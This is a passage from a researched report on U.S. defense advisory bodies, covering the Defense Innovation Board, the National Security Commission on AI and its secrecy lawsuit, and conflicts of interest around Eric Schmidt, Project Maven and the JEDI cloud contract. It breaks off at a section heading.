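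The DIB's additions were mostly practical. It published drafts as it worked, discussed them with congressional staff, and attached a plan for each recommendation and template legislation for the main ones.

| Recommendation, May 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|
| One or more new pathways for buying software | Congress required them in section 800 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 (December 2019). DoD set the rules in Instruction 5000.87 (October 2020). |
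| A single budget item for developing, buying and maintaining software | From fiscal 2021 Congress let a small group of pilot programs use one, called Budget Activity 8. |
| Software development units in every service | The Army opened a software factory in Austin in 2021. The Air Force already had Kessel Run. |
| Security approvals that one DoD office can accept from another | In January 2025 the board asked for a group of senior leaders to track DoD's recent changes on this. |

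Of the board's recommendations, the software pathway most closely matches the text Congress adopted. The board asked for pathways that put "continuous integration and delivery" first, and Congress used the same phrase in the title of section 800 seven months later. The phrase is standard among programmers, so the shared wording does not prove copying, but Congress had commissioned the study and the board had supplied draft legislation. DoD had planned to try out some recommendations in fiscal 2020 and extend them through the following year's act, according to MeriTalk's *Defense Innovation Board Calls for Overhaul in DoD Software Acquisition*. Congress acted on the pathway a year ahead of that plan.

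The result was less ambitious than the study, giving programs on the pathway a year to get their first version into use, twice as long as the board proposed. Congress was even more cautious about the budget. Separate categories let its members see whether DoD is spending on new systems or maintaining old ones, which is harder with a single item. Schmidt had said that any change should preserve transparency, but he did not explain how.

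In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and made the pathway the preferred route for all software development. He also ordered officials to use by default two contracting methods that DIU had relied on for years. In a commercial solutions opening, officials describe a problem and companies propose solutions. An "other transaction" is an agreement that is exempt from most ordinary procurement regulations.

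### How a general rule can favor some firms

Suppose the Army needs software to schedule truck repairs, and two hypothetical companies, Arden and Birch, want the work. Arden is an established defense contractor with no such product, but it has people who can write a bid that addresses 300 requirements and an accounting system that government auditors have approved. Birch sells repair-scheduling software to trucking companies and has never had a military contract.

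If the Army publishes its 300 requirements, Arden will probably win, because Birch's product meets only 240 of them and Birch cannot afford to build the rest. If the Army instead describes the problem, asks for a working demonstration within 30 days and offers a fixed price without an audit, Birch will probably win, because Arden has nothing to show. Although neither set of rules names a company, an adviser who helps change the rules and has invested in several firms like Birch can expect some of them to do better.

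Ethics law rarely gets in the way, because buying rules for the whole department are broad policy or, at most, matters of general applicability.

The favored class of "nontraditional" contractors can include very large technology companies as well as start-ups. For most purposes, a contractor is nontraditional if it has not recently held a DoD contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards.

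A general rule can be worth a lot to one company. Since 1994 federal law has required agencies to prefer commercial products that meet their needs. In 2016 Palantir used this law to win a lawsuit against the Army, which had planned to commission a new intelligence system without properly checking whether it could buy an existing one. The Army chose Palantir in 2019 after a competition.

Birch's software might well be cheaper and better, and a disinterested adviser could recommend the same rule change. A better test of the advisers' self-interest is whether they also recommended changes that would hurt firms like their own. The 2019 study did so to some extent by recommending that the services write more of their own software, which would take work from every supplier. But it also repeated the board's earlier advice on source code, which covered only software written specifically for DoD.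 Under that advice, Arden would have to hand over its code, while Birch could keep its commercial product secret.

### The call for a larger Defense Innovation Unit

The board had supported DIU since making its first proposals. On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, it asked Congress and DoD to turn the unit into a "cross-service 'Sherpa'", a guide to help new suppliers from first contact with the military through to production (Maher, 2025, *DIB suggests Pentagon expand innovation arm into 'cross-service Sherpa'*). The board recommended more staff, contracting officers who could work for all the services, and outside technology scouts. It also said that DIU needed a "Series C" (late-round start-up funding) investment from Congress (Federal News Network, 2025, *DoD advisory board calls on the Pentagon to expand DIU*).

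The board also wanted to reduce the work required of suppliers. It proposed that DoD stop auditing fixed-price contracts worth less than $2 million. Auditors have less to check on these contracts because the company pays for its own overruns, though the fixed price can still be too high. The board's bolder suggestion was to let companies compete to sell computer systems before meeting the security rules, and to hold them liable if something went wrong. Liability can cover some of the damage from a breach, but it can't restore the secrecy of stolen military data.

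Four members had prepared the report: Gilda Barabino, a college president; Mary Meeker, a venture investor; Ryan Swann, a data executive at the fund manager Vanguard; and Will Roper, a former head of Air Force buying who now ran a software start-up. Investors like Meeker and founders like Roper are among those who would gain most from a larger DIU, although the advice was general enough that they were probably free to give it.

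The Defense Innovation Board's transcript of the meeting shows how the ethics rules worked in practice. When members voted on a separate report about drones, Roper said that he was recused but gave no reason. Michael Bloomberg, the board's chair and the billionaire founder of a financial data company, replied that he hadn't known recusal was an option. Roper then voted for the DIU report, as did the other five members whose names Bloomberg called.

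There was little public scrutiny. The board's federal officer said that the Federal Register notice had appeared the same day, although the rules normally required 15 days' notice, and that because of "time restrictions" nobody had sent written comments beforehand.

By then others had done much of what the board wanted. *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says* (Albon, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made DIU report directly to him in 2023. For fiscal 2024 Congress gave the unit close to $1 billion ($983 million according to Albon, $938 million according to Federal News Network), roughly ten times what the Pentagon had requested. House appropriators wanted more than $1.3 billion the next year for DIU and similar efforts.

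There was also a case for waiting to give DIU a larger role until its progress had been assessed. In February 2025, GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) called for DIU to make that assessment.

In July 2025 Congress included $2 billion in its budget reconciliation law to expand DIU's work bringing commercial technology into military use. The unit's director, Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, resigned the following month. In January 2026 Hegseth made DIU a field activity, which serves the whole department, and the Pentagon named Owen West, a former assistant defense secretary, to run it. These steps fit the board's idea of an office working across the services, but Congress had begun expanding DIU more than a year earlier and would probably have continued without the board's report.

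## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

While Eric Schmidt was chairing the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), he also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission in the annual defense act of August 2018 to study how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. Its subjects included research funding, the workforce, work with allies, ethics and the risks of military use, so it could advise on far more than how the Pentagon was run.

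### A commission that answered to Congress

A defense secretary had created the DIB, helped choose its members and could ignore its recommendations. Congress gave the NSCAI 15 seats and set its deadlines in law. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees made most of the appointments, and the secretaries of defense and commerce made the rest, so both parties had a say and no single official chose the membership. Members served for the life of the commission, which was due to end in October 2020 until Congress extended it by a year.

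The commission had no more power to make decisions than the board did. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a ruling on the commission's secrecy, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that it could only review and report, and saw no sign that it could compel testimony. Its advantage was that it reported to Congress as well as the president, and Congress could turn a recommendation into law without waiting for the Pentagon to agree.

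The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy and open government, brought the lawsuit. It listed the members as of December 2019:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy defense secretary |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services |
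| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant, Cypress International; former assistant defense secretary for acquisition |
| William Mark | Division director, SRI International, a research institute |
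| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Jose-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University |
| Mignon Clyburn | Fellow, Open Society Foundation; former member of the Federal Communications Commission |

Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for four companies that sold cloud computing, which AI projects use in large amounts. No commissioner came from the arms control groups that had pressed the DIB for firm limits, though the commission later said it had consulted civil society organizations.

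### Memos, staff and draft bills

Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, had been chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser. He ran a full-time staff and borrowed civilian and military personnel from government agencies, as he acknowledged in *Letter from the Executive Director*. Agencies usually take months to approve such loans but agreed to these almost at once, according to AI Today (2025), a magazine that promotes the commission's successor. The commissioners, who had other jobs, met as a group every other month, and each of their four working groups met monthly.

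According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission had already delivered an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two more quarterly memos. This schedule suited the annual defense act, because a proposal that missed one year's bill could go into the next.

The commission also drafted bills and executive orders. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* include legislative language and a table of recommended funding. The draft bills saved congressional staff a lot of work by specifying which law to amend, which official has to act and by when, details that a recommendation to "improve technical hiring" leaves open. Drafting bills also means that the advisers choose details that few lawmakers will have time to check.

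### The lawsuit over secrecy

In its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, including five of the full commission. It did not open any of them to the public or announce them in the Federal Register. EPIC requested records from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the commission in September, and sued later that month.

EPIC's lawsuit relied on FACA and on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records that an agency holds. The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" under FOIA. Judge McFadden rejected this on 3 December 2019, because Congress had made the commission an establishment in the executive branch, which FOIA covers. He compared the government's invitation not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child" (EPIC 2019).

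After the court ruled that the commission was an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. On 1 June 2020 McFadden rejected this argument too. The act that created the commission had expressly exempted a similar body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from both FOIA and FACA. Congress gave the AI commission no such exemption, either in that act or when it extended the commission's term. The judge saw no conflict between answering requests for old records and publishing new ones.

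FACA does not cover a committee made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, and the government argued as a fallback that the commissioners qualified because they were legally federal employees. McFadden ruled that they were temporary employees who worked intermittently. He quoted a 1993 appeals court warning that agencies could otherwise escape FACA by appointing ten private citizens for two days. Had the government won, it could have claimed the same exemption for many other short-lived groups of outside experts.

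FACA itself does not give outsiders a right to sue. EPIC instead won through a writ of mandamus, a court order that requires officials to carry out a legal duty.

The commission handed over fourteen batches of records between January 2020 and February 2021. They included an outside party's presentation endorsing AI tools for screening job applicants. An internal report on China called the consequences of the country's surveillance "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. Later batches contained emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore, and showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

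The ruling also changed how the commission worked. The commission then held five public sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The preface to its final report presents this openness as one of its guiding principles and does not mention the lawsuit. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to EPIC (2021). But the commission had already sent Congress its first set of recommendations before the June 2020 ruling, and outsiders had not been able to watch the members develop them.

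### The final report of March 2021

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It ran to 756 pages and treated AI as a contest with China that the United States was not ready to win. Its main proposals were these:

- **Civilian research:** double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, with some of the money going through a new National Technology Foundation, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported.
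- **Military research:** raise the Pentagon's spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Army Times.
- **New bodies:** create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, and a steering committee on emerging technology in DoD.
- **Skills:** found an accredited academy to train technologists for the civil service, an idea that Defense One (2021) said had already interested Congress.
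- **Military readiness:** make DoD "AI-ready" by 2025, with basic digital skills for troops and the software and infrastructure they need, a goal set out in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*.
- **Civil liberties:** require risk assessments of government AI, appoint an independent auditor for AI systems and give the existing federal privacy board a role in overseeing them.

EPIC listed the civil liberties proposals with approval, but complained that the commission had not asked Congress to ban or limit any use of AI and had left the question of legal restrictions to a future task force.

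### Autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI concluded that forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons had been properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator had authorized their use. It judged that DoD's existing procedures could ensure this and found little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous ones. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

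An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, pointed out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. A commander could therefore meet the commission's condition of human authorization by approving the release of a weapon that then picks its own targets. The article argued that the commission should have looked harder at what this unpredictability means for civilians and for the law of war.

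The commission's confidence in DoD procedures looks less justified now. The main procedure is the directive on autonomy in weapons, which any defense secretary can rewrite. GAO's 2026 survey showed that DoD's practice on AI can be far from its written guidance, though the survey did not examine weapons reviews.

The commission went further on nuclear weapons than the DIB, which had declined to write a ban into its principles. It asked the government to state publicly that only humans may authorize nuclear use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It accepted AI in supporting roles such as detecting launches. It also proposed talks with both countries on how AI might escalate a crisis, common standards with allies, and research on how to verify arms control agreements and stop the spread of autonomous weapons.

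These positions are in some tension. The commission noted that nobody could currently verify arms control for AI weapons, yet it thought a pledge not to automate nuclear launches would calm fears even without verification, because countries that trust each other to keep it have less reason to automate their own. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could make the same argument. The best reply is that governments would be more tempted to cheat on a general ban, since faster and more accurate conventional weapons could win battles, while most governments would gain little from letting software launch nuclear weapons.

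### Did more than 100 recommendations become law?

It is unclear how many of the commission's recommendations became law. Some accounts say more than 100, but nobody can check that number without a list matching each recommendation to a provision. In March 2021 the commission itself wrote only that Congress had adopted "a number of" its recommendations in the defense act for fiscal 2021. Another estimate is that Congress or the executive branch had carried out about 20 percent of them by December 2024. The 100 and 20 percent figures could both be right only if the commission made more than 500 recommendations. That is possible if one counts every step in every memo and blueprint, since a single memo from July 2020 contained 35 actions, but most people would not call each step a recommendation.

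CSC 2.0, the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, has a better method. It publishes a yearly scorecard of the commission's March 2020 recommendations. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) uses five grades, from "implemented" down to "significant barriers", so a half-finished reform does not count as a success. CSC 2.0 is also assessing its own predecessor's work, but readers can dispute a grade more easily than a total.

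Three provisions show why the grades matter.

The first is the Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology. According to Army Times, the commission had recommended this type of executive group, and the defense act for fiscal 2021 provided for a similar one. The act became law two months before the commission's final report, but the commission still asked in that report for a committee with three chairs, so it evidently did not think Congress had settled the matter. The DIB shares credit for the idea because it had also proposed an AI steering committee in 2019.

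The second and third come from the act for fiscal 2022. According to Defense Daily, Bajraktari had said that the commissioners would concentrate on getting proposals into that act. Lamberth (2021), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, found that the act created pathways for "digital career fields" and a pilot program for the "agile acquisition of technologies for warfighters", and listed both as areas where Congress had followed the commission. Lamberth matched themes, a looser test than comparing the commission's draft text with the statute. The DIB had been calling for digital careers and faster buying for years, and a pilot is much less than a new buying system. Lamberth also regretted what Congress had left out, including stronger measures to recruit talent and more investment in research infrastructure.

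The commission probably contributed to all three, since it had the right audience and had supplied draft bills. But they reorganize offices, careers and procedures, which are easy changes for Congress to approve.

### The money that did not come

The commission's plan for civilian research called for $2 billion in 2022, doubling each year to $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government actually spent about $3.3 billion that year, about a fifth of the target, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, found that spending had stayed near that level for four years, even though the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more. Congress has to pass a separate law to provide the money it authorizes.

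The commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, acknowledged in a paper on research funding, SCSP (2024), that federal spending on AI research "falls far short" of the $32 billion target. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argued that public money was still needed because companies underinvest in research whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as work on privacy, cybersecurity and understanding how AI models work.

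### The case for and against the commission

The underinvestment argument is also the best defense of the commission's motives. The commission's most expensive proposal would have funded open-ended research, much of it at universities, rather than purchases from Oracle or Amazon. The commission also asked for audits and risk assessments that would have required extra work from suppliers. Commissioners appointed by both parties agreed on all of this unanimously, and their proposals were specific enough for Congress to enact or reject.

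Critics can answer that AI researchers rent a lot of computing power, so a sixteenfold rise in research spending would have brought business to the four cloud companies with executives on the commission. Schmidt was also investing in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Most of the proposed increase never came, so nobody can tell how much the companies would have gained.

The stronger criticism is that the members treated the adoption of AI for defense as settled. Their 2019 interim report called it "an urgent national imperative", as Breaking Defense reported, though they added that they were not glorifying AI-enabled war. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described an effort aimed from the start at American leadership in a struggle to turn AI into weapons. A commission with that aim will tend to see a ban as a handicap. But Congress set the aim when it asked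 for ways "to advance the development" of AI. A panel of skeptics would have struggled to answer that request, and different members might have changed the safeguards more than the direction.

### The privately funded successor

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) the same month with money from his family's philanthropy. According to AI Today, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger suggested modeling it on a project he had run for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. Schmidt became chair, and Bajraktari and much of the commission's team moved with him. SCSP's first major report called the years 2025 to 2030 critical to the competition with China, according to Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* (2022).

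SCSP is a private nonprofit that publishes its own ideas. Such organizations are normally subject to neither FACA nor FOIA, so the openness that EPIC won in court did not carry over to SCSP. But the group also has no official standing, and has to win attention as other think tanks do.

In 2025 SCSP ran a three-day AI exposition in Washington, held workshops at universities and launched an online course for middle managers in national security agencies, which it hoped about 25,000 federal workers would complete. It also argued for a national program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. That September, *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) updated SCSP's proposed military strategy. Training officials may be the most effective of these efforts, since the people who take the course will later write requirements and choose software.

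In its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026), SCSP said it was continuing the commission's mission. The proposed rule covered federal grants, which pay for much of the university research that the commission had wanted to expand. SCSP submitted the response on 13 July 2026 through the public comment website.

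## Contracts and investments of serving advisers: Google, Amazon and Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt advised the government on military AI for more than five years while he held stakes in companies that could sell it. He became chair of the Defense Innovation Board (DIB) in March 2016 and still held the post in September 2020, when Fortune (2020) reported his call for billions more in AI research. He also led the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) until it closed in October 2021. A Pentagon employee, several news organizations and a senator have questioned his advising the government while holding these investments. Some of them raised similar doubts about Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whom DoD had named to the DIB.

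### Google's subcontract on Project Maven

The board's members toured military sites in the spring and summer of 2016, including Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which the Air Force flies drones. Schmidt watched video there of a Predator drone tracking and destroying a truck, according to *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (2019), an investigation by Bandler, Tsui and Burke for ProPublica and Fortune. One operator complained about having to switch between systems with a joystick while flying the aircraft and following a moving target. Dozens of people sat watching video feeds on the operations floor, and one visitor remarked that recognition software could do most of this work more efficiently and accurately.

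A little more than a year later, Google won a subcontract to supply that type of software to Project Maven, while Schmidt was both chair of the DIB and executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bandler and colleagues valued the subcontract at $17 million, while other accounts put it at $9 million. Either sum was trivial for Alphabet, whose revenue passed $100 billion that year, but Google expected the work to grow.

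Schmidt saw the Pentagon's problem from the inside before his company sold it a solution, which looks bad. But it was public knowledge that the military had more drone video than its analysts could watch, and Google was one of the leading developers of image recognition. The main contractor also normally picks a subcontractor, so an adviser who wanted to steer the work to Google would probably have had to influence the contractor as well as the Pentagon.

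Schmidt has said that he had no part in the Pentagon's selection of Google, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile in The Wire China. Northrop found no evidence that Google received preferential treatment because of him. A person close to the board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had been unaware of Google's involvement in Maven. He may not have known in 2017, since the chairman of a company as large as Alphabet might not hear about one small subcontract, but it is hard to believe that he was still unaware in the spring of 2018, when thousands of Google employees were protesting against the work. Google declined to comment on the record.

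The board may have had a closer connection to Maven than the tour, because people from its "teams" sat on the project's steering group. If a Google executive was among them while the project was choosing suppliers, that person risked breaking section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The board's July 2017 minutes do not name these people.

### Roma Laster's objections

Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the board's designated federal officer, responsible for making sure members followed the rules. Her dispute with Schmidt began over travel. At first the defense secretary's chief of staff had to approve each stop of every trip Schmidt made. Three people told Bandler and colleagues that James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, gave Schmidt and the other members permission to go anywhere and talk to anyone, except about the most secret programs. DoD replied that Schmidt's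 privileges were "no more and no less" than under Ash Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, said all members had full access and that Mattis "insisted on it".

Bandler and colleagues counted three members with direct or indirect jobs at Google and two at United Technologies, which also sold to the Pentagon. Laster worried that other suppliers would accuse DoD of giving these companies an unfair advantage, and she asked her superiors how to apply Mattis's instructions. According to the grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis. Her boss told her to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again, saying Schmidt "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits".

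Laster also wrote a memo about a briefing at which Schmidt asked which cloud company was handling a data project. When the briefer said Amazon, Schmidt asked whether they had considered other providers. Laster called this a "point of concern" because Google sold cloud services too. The project already had a supplier, so Schmidt was discussing a specific company's business rather than cloud computing in general, though any competent adviser might ask the same question because relying on one supplier is risky. One question probably falls short of the "substantial" participation that section 208 prohibits, but as chairman of a rival cloud company, Schmidt should have left it for someone else to ask.

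DoD removed Laster from the board in November 2017 and denied her grievance, though she kept a job in the department. A former official said she lost the post "because she insisted on them following the rules". A supporter of the Silicon Valley members called the dispute a "textbook example" of bureaucrats using rules to slow change. Laster declined to comment to Northrop because of a nondisclosure agreement, and Schmidt declined to discuss the ProPublica article.

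Much of this story therefore rests on Laster's own documents and on anonymous officials. Whoever was right, the system had a weakness, because Laster worked for the department that wanted the board's advice and her superiors could replace her.

### The board seat Bezos never took

Laster's other warning concerned Bezos, who was on Carter's July 2016 list but a year later had not completed the background check for a security clearance. Staff still arranged for Mattis to swear him in at Amazon's Seattle headquarters in August 2017. On 8 August, Laster emailed Mattis's chief of staff to warn him about the missing check and added that defense secretaries do not hold swearing-in events. Officials canceled the ceremony hours before it was due to start. An Amazon spokesperson told Bandler and colleagues that the company had provided all the information DoD requested and had understood that Bezos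 did not need a clearance.

Bezos never served on the board, though in April 2017 Sally Donnelly, Mattis's senior adviser, listed his membership among seven reasons for Mattis to meet him. When Mattis wanted to see him again that October, an ethics lawyer confirmed that Bezos was "not a member (or even a quasi-member)", according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). The lawyer therefore saw no problem under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If Bezos had joined the board, a private dinner between the two men would have needed more care.

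### How the Pentagon decided to buy a cloud

Mattis still visited Amazon on 10 August. He talked to Bezos about leadership, and Amazon's executives then made their case for cloud computing, in which the Pentagon would replace its 2,215 data centers with computing power rented over the internet. The next day he went to Google, where its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told him there was "no way around going to the cloud". Milo Medin, a Google vice president who also sat on the DIB, was with Pichai, so a serving adviser was representing the supplier while it urged the secretary to buy what it sold. The investigators do not report anything Medin said.

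The board's staff helped organize the trip and act on its result. The DIB's executive director traveled with Mattis and wrote the aims for his meetings with the companies. Another staff member wrote that by the end Mattis had gone from "skeptical to convinced". Mattis told the executive director and others to write a memo on how to move the department to the cloud. The executive director called Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of software engineers hired largely from technology companies. On 13 September, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan set up a steering group and put Lynch's team in charge of the first phase.

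These first-hand accounts are good evidence that conversations with cloud companies helped persuade Mattis, but weaker evidence of the board's influence. The DIB had recommended cloud computing in January 2017, and Schmidt pressed Mattis on it in person. But Congress had passed a law telling DoD to plan a move to the cloud in December 2011, more than four years before the board existed. Mattis also told investigators that the Central Intelligence Agency, which had already moved to a cloud, was "adamant" that the cloud had improved security.

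Lynch wanted a single cloud provider for the whole department. He argued that one cloud would let programmers fix software everywhere at once and that DoD lacked the expertise to manage several suppliers. Other officials thought keeping everything with one company would make the data more vulnerable and create a monopoly. Lynch's view won, and in July 2018 DoD invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

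The draft terms had already caused an argument. They required a provider to have at least three data centers more than 150 miles apart, and to be big enough that JEDI would make up no more than half of its cloud's data load. Few companies could meet both conditions, and Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, complained to President Trump at a private dinner that only Amazon could win. Google withdrew, saying that DoD should split the work among several providers. DoD eliminated IBM and Oracle for failing to meet the requirements, leaving Amazon and Microsoft.

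### What the inspector general found

The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, opened its review in June 2019 and published it in April 2020. Its staff interviewed more than 80 people and examined about 31 gigabytes of email. The office concluded that awarding the contract to a single company was lawful and reasonable, that the requirements did not overly restrict competition, and that officials had followed the rules in comparing bids. It did not judge whether Microsoft, which had won the contract on 25 October 2019, had made the better offer.

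The investigators also cleared Mattis of favoring Amazon, because he and his staff had met a wide range of companies and taken ethics advice on the meetings. They described three occasions on which he met Amazon's leaders:

- a dinner in London in March 2017 that included Teresa Carlson, who ran Amazon's cloud sales to governments;
- the visit to Seattle in August 2017;
- a dinner with Bezos and Carlson in Washington on 17 January 2018, while DoD was finalizing the draft terms.

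In the same period Mattis met the chief executives of Google, Apple and Microsoft once each. Oracle asked for a meeting when Mattis was abroad, so Shanahan met Catz instead. By this count Amazon had more of Mattis's time than any rival. The investigators found no important difference in the substance of the meetings. Participants in the Washington dinner said it was about leadership and innovation, with only a brief mention of the cloud. An Amazon spokesperson told Bandler and colleagues that the dinner "had nothing to do with the JEDI procurement".

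Donnelly helped arrange the Washington dinner. Before joining DoD, she owned SBD Advisors, a consulting firm that advised Amazon's cloud business. On 18 April 2017 she emailed a colleague that they should "take no action to help" Amazon get a meeting with Mattis, but five days later she sent the same colleague seven reasons to hold one. The inspector general's staff accepted that Mattis's chief of staff had made the scheduling decisions.

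Donnelly's finances attracted more criticism. In January 2017 she had sold her share of SBD Advisors for $1.56 million to André Pienaar, who was at the London dinner and whose investment firm, C5 Capital, worked with Amazon. The sale agreement called for two installments, but she received four payments of $390,000. The Intercept (2021) reported that she received one payment in the month of the dinner and left it off a financial disclosure form. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, she declared the first payment in May 2017 and the other three when she left in 2018, and Pentagon ethics lawyers found her in compliance. Amazon has denied that its work with Pienaar's firm was related to JEDI.

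Two officials did break ethics rules. Deap Ubhi, a former Amazon employee on Lynch's team, agreed by email on 3 October 2017 to return to the company. He then took part in market research for the cloud project, including a meeting with Amazon on 18 October. When he finally recused himself, he gave the false reason that Amazon might buy his start-up. The investigators concluded that his contribution was too small and too early to give Amazon any advantage. Stacy Cummings, a senior buying official, joined discussions about the contract while owning between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock, more than the small-holdings exemption allowed. The investigators found that Cummings had not influenced the award either.

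Both were regular DoD staff, not outside advisers. The inspector general's office examined the conduct of seven officials, none of them DIB members, so its findings do not show whether Schmidt, Medin or the board acted improperly.

Ubhi's refusal to be interviewed also limited the review. *Amazon to File Lawsuit After Losing $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Deal* (Nix, 2019) reported that Amazon blamed its defeat on bias, and a former aide to Mattis wrote that Trump had told Mattis to "screw Amazon". The investigators could not fully test these claims because DoD lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about talks with the White House. However, the officials who compared the bids said that nobody had pressured them.

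A Pentagon spokesman said the review confirmed that DoD had acted "fairly and in accordance with the law", according to The Hill's *Pentagon watchdog unable to ‘definitively’ determine if White House influenced JEDI contract*. The Intercept (2019) reported that three earlier reviews, two by DoD and one by GAO, had also found that conflicts of interest had not affected the process. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, was not satisfied and cited a report that the inspector general's office had omitted evidence of corruption. Grassley (2021), a memorandum from Senate staff to the senator, covers new allegations about the office's work.

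### Four suppliers instead of one

In February 2020 a federal court halted work on JEDI, finding that Amazon would probably prove that DoD had erred in evaluating part of Microsoft's bid. DoD canceled the contract in July 2021, saying that it no longer met its needs. In 2022 DoD gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon places on a new cloud contract worth up to $9 billion (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026).

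Executives from all four companies had served on the NSCAI. Catz and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, served together while their companies were competing for JEDI. The advisers' employers did gain, in that they won work after the advice, but they were also the big American cloud providers and would have been the obvious candidates without the commission. The JEDI award does not fit the suspicion of favoritism well. Google did not bid, Amazon lost, and Microsoft, the winner, had nobody on Carter's original list for the DIB, although one of its executives, Kurt DelBene, was a member by the end of the month in which it won.

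### Schmidt's start-ups

Outsiders can see much less of what an investor owns in start-ups than in Google. In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC and Kate Kaye of Protocol, a technology news site, published separate investigations of Schmidt's holdings. Senator Elizabeth Warren combined their findings, which concern three companies, in her letter of 13 December 2022 to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin (Warren 2022).

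Rebellion Defense makes AI software for the military. Lynch founded it after leaving the Defense Digital Service, and Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in it. The Air Force selected Rebellion as one of dozens of companies that could compete for orders on the Advanced Battle Management System, a network meant to supply forces with information from across the battlefield. Rebellion could receive up to $950 million, the same ceiling as the other companies, but it had to compete for each order and could have earned very little.

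Duality Technologies, another of the firm's investments, makes software for analyzing encrypted data. It won contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency while Schmidt was leading the NSCAI. Schmidt invested personally in Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. Warren did not mention any government contract for Beacon, so her complaint about it is only that Schmidt held an AI investment while recommending more federal support for AI.

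| Company | Adviser and service | Adviser's interest | Government business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Schmidt, chair of the DIB from March 2016 | Executive chairman of its parent company in 2017, and a large shareholder | Maven subcontract, 2017 |
| Amazon | Bezos, on the DIB list of July 2016 but never sworn in | Founder and chief executive | Lost JEDI in October 2019; one of four suppliers on the 2022 cloud contract |
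| Rebellion Defense | Schmidt, chair of the DIB and the NSCAI | On its board by August 2019; investment through Innovation Endeavors | Place on an Air Force contract; Warren gives no date |
| Duality Technologies | Schmidt, chair of the NSCAI | Investment through Innovation Endeavors | Research agency contracts while he was chair |
| Beacon | Schmidt, chair of the NSCAI | Personal investment | None named by Warren |

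The dates overlap for Google and Duality. They probably overlap for Rebellion too, because Protocol found that some of the investments and awards fell within Schmidt's years as chair. But the table does not show when Innovation Endeavors bought its stakes or how large they were. The often repeated figure of more than $2 billion invested in AI companies does not help much, because it combines Schmidt's money with that of his business partners.

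### What he disclosed and what the law allowed

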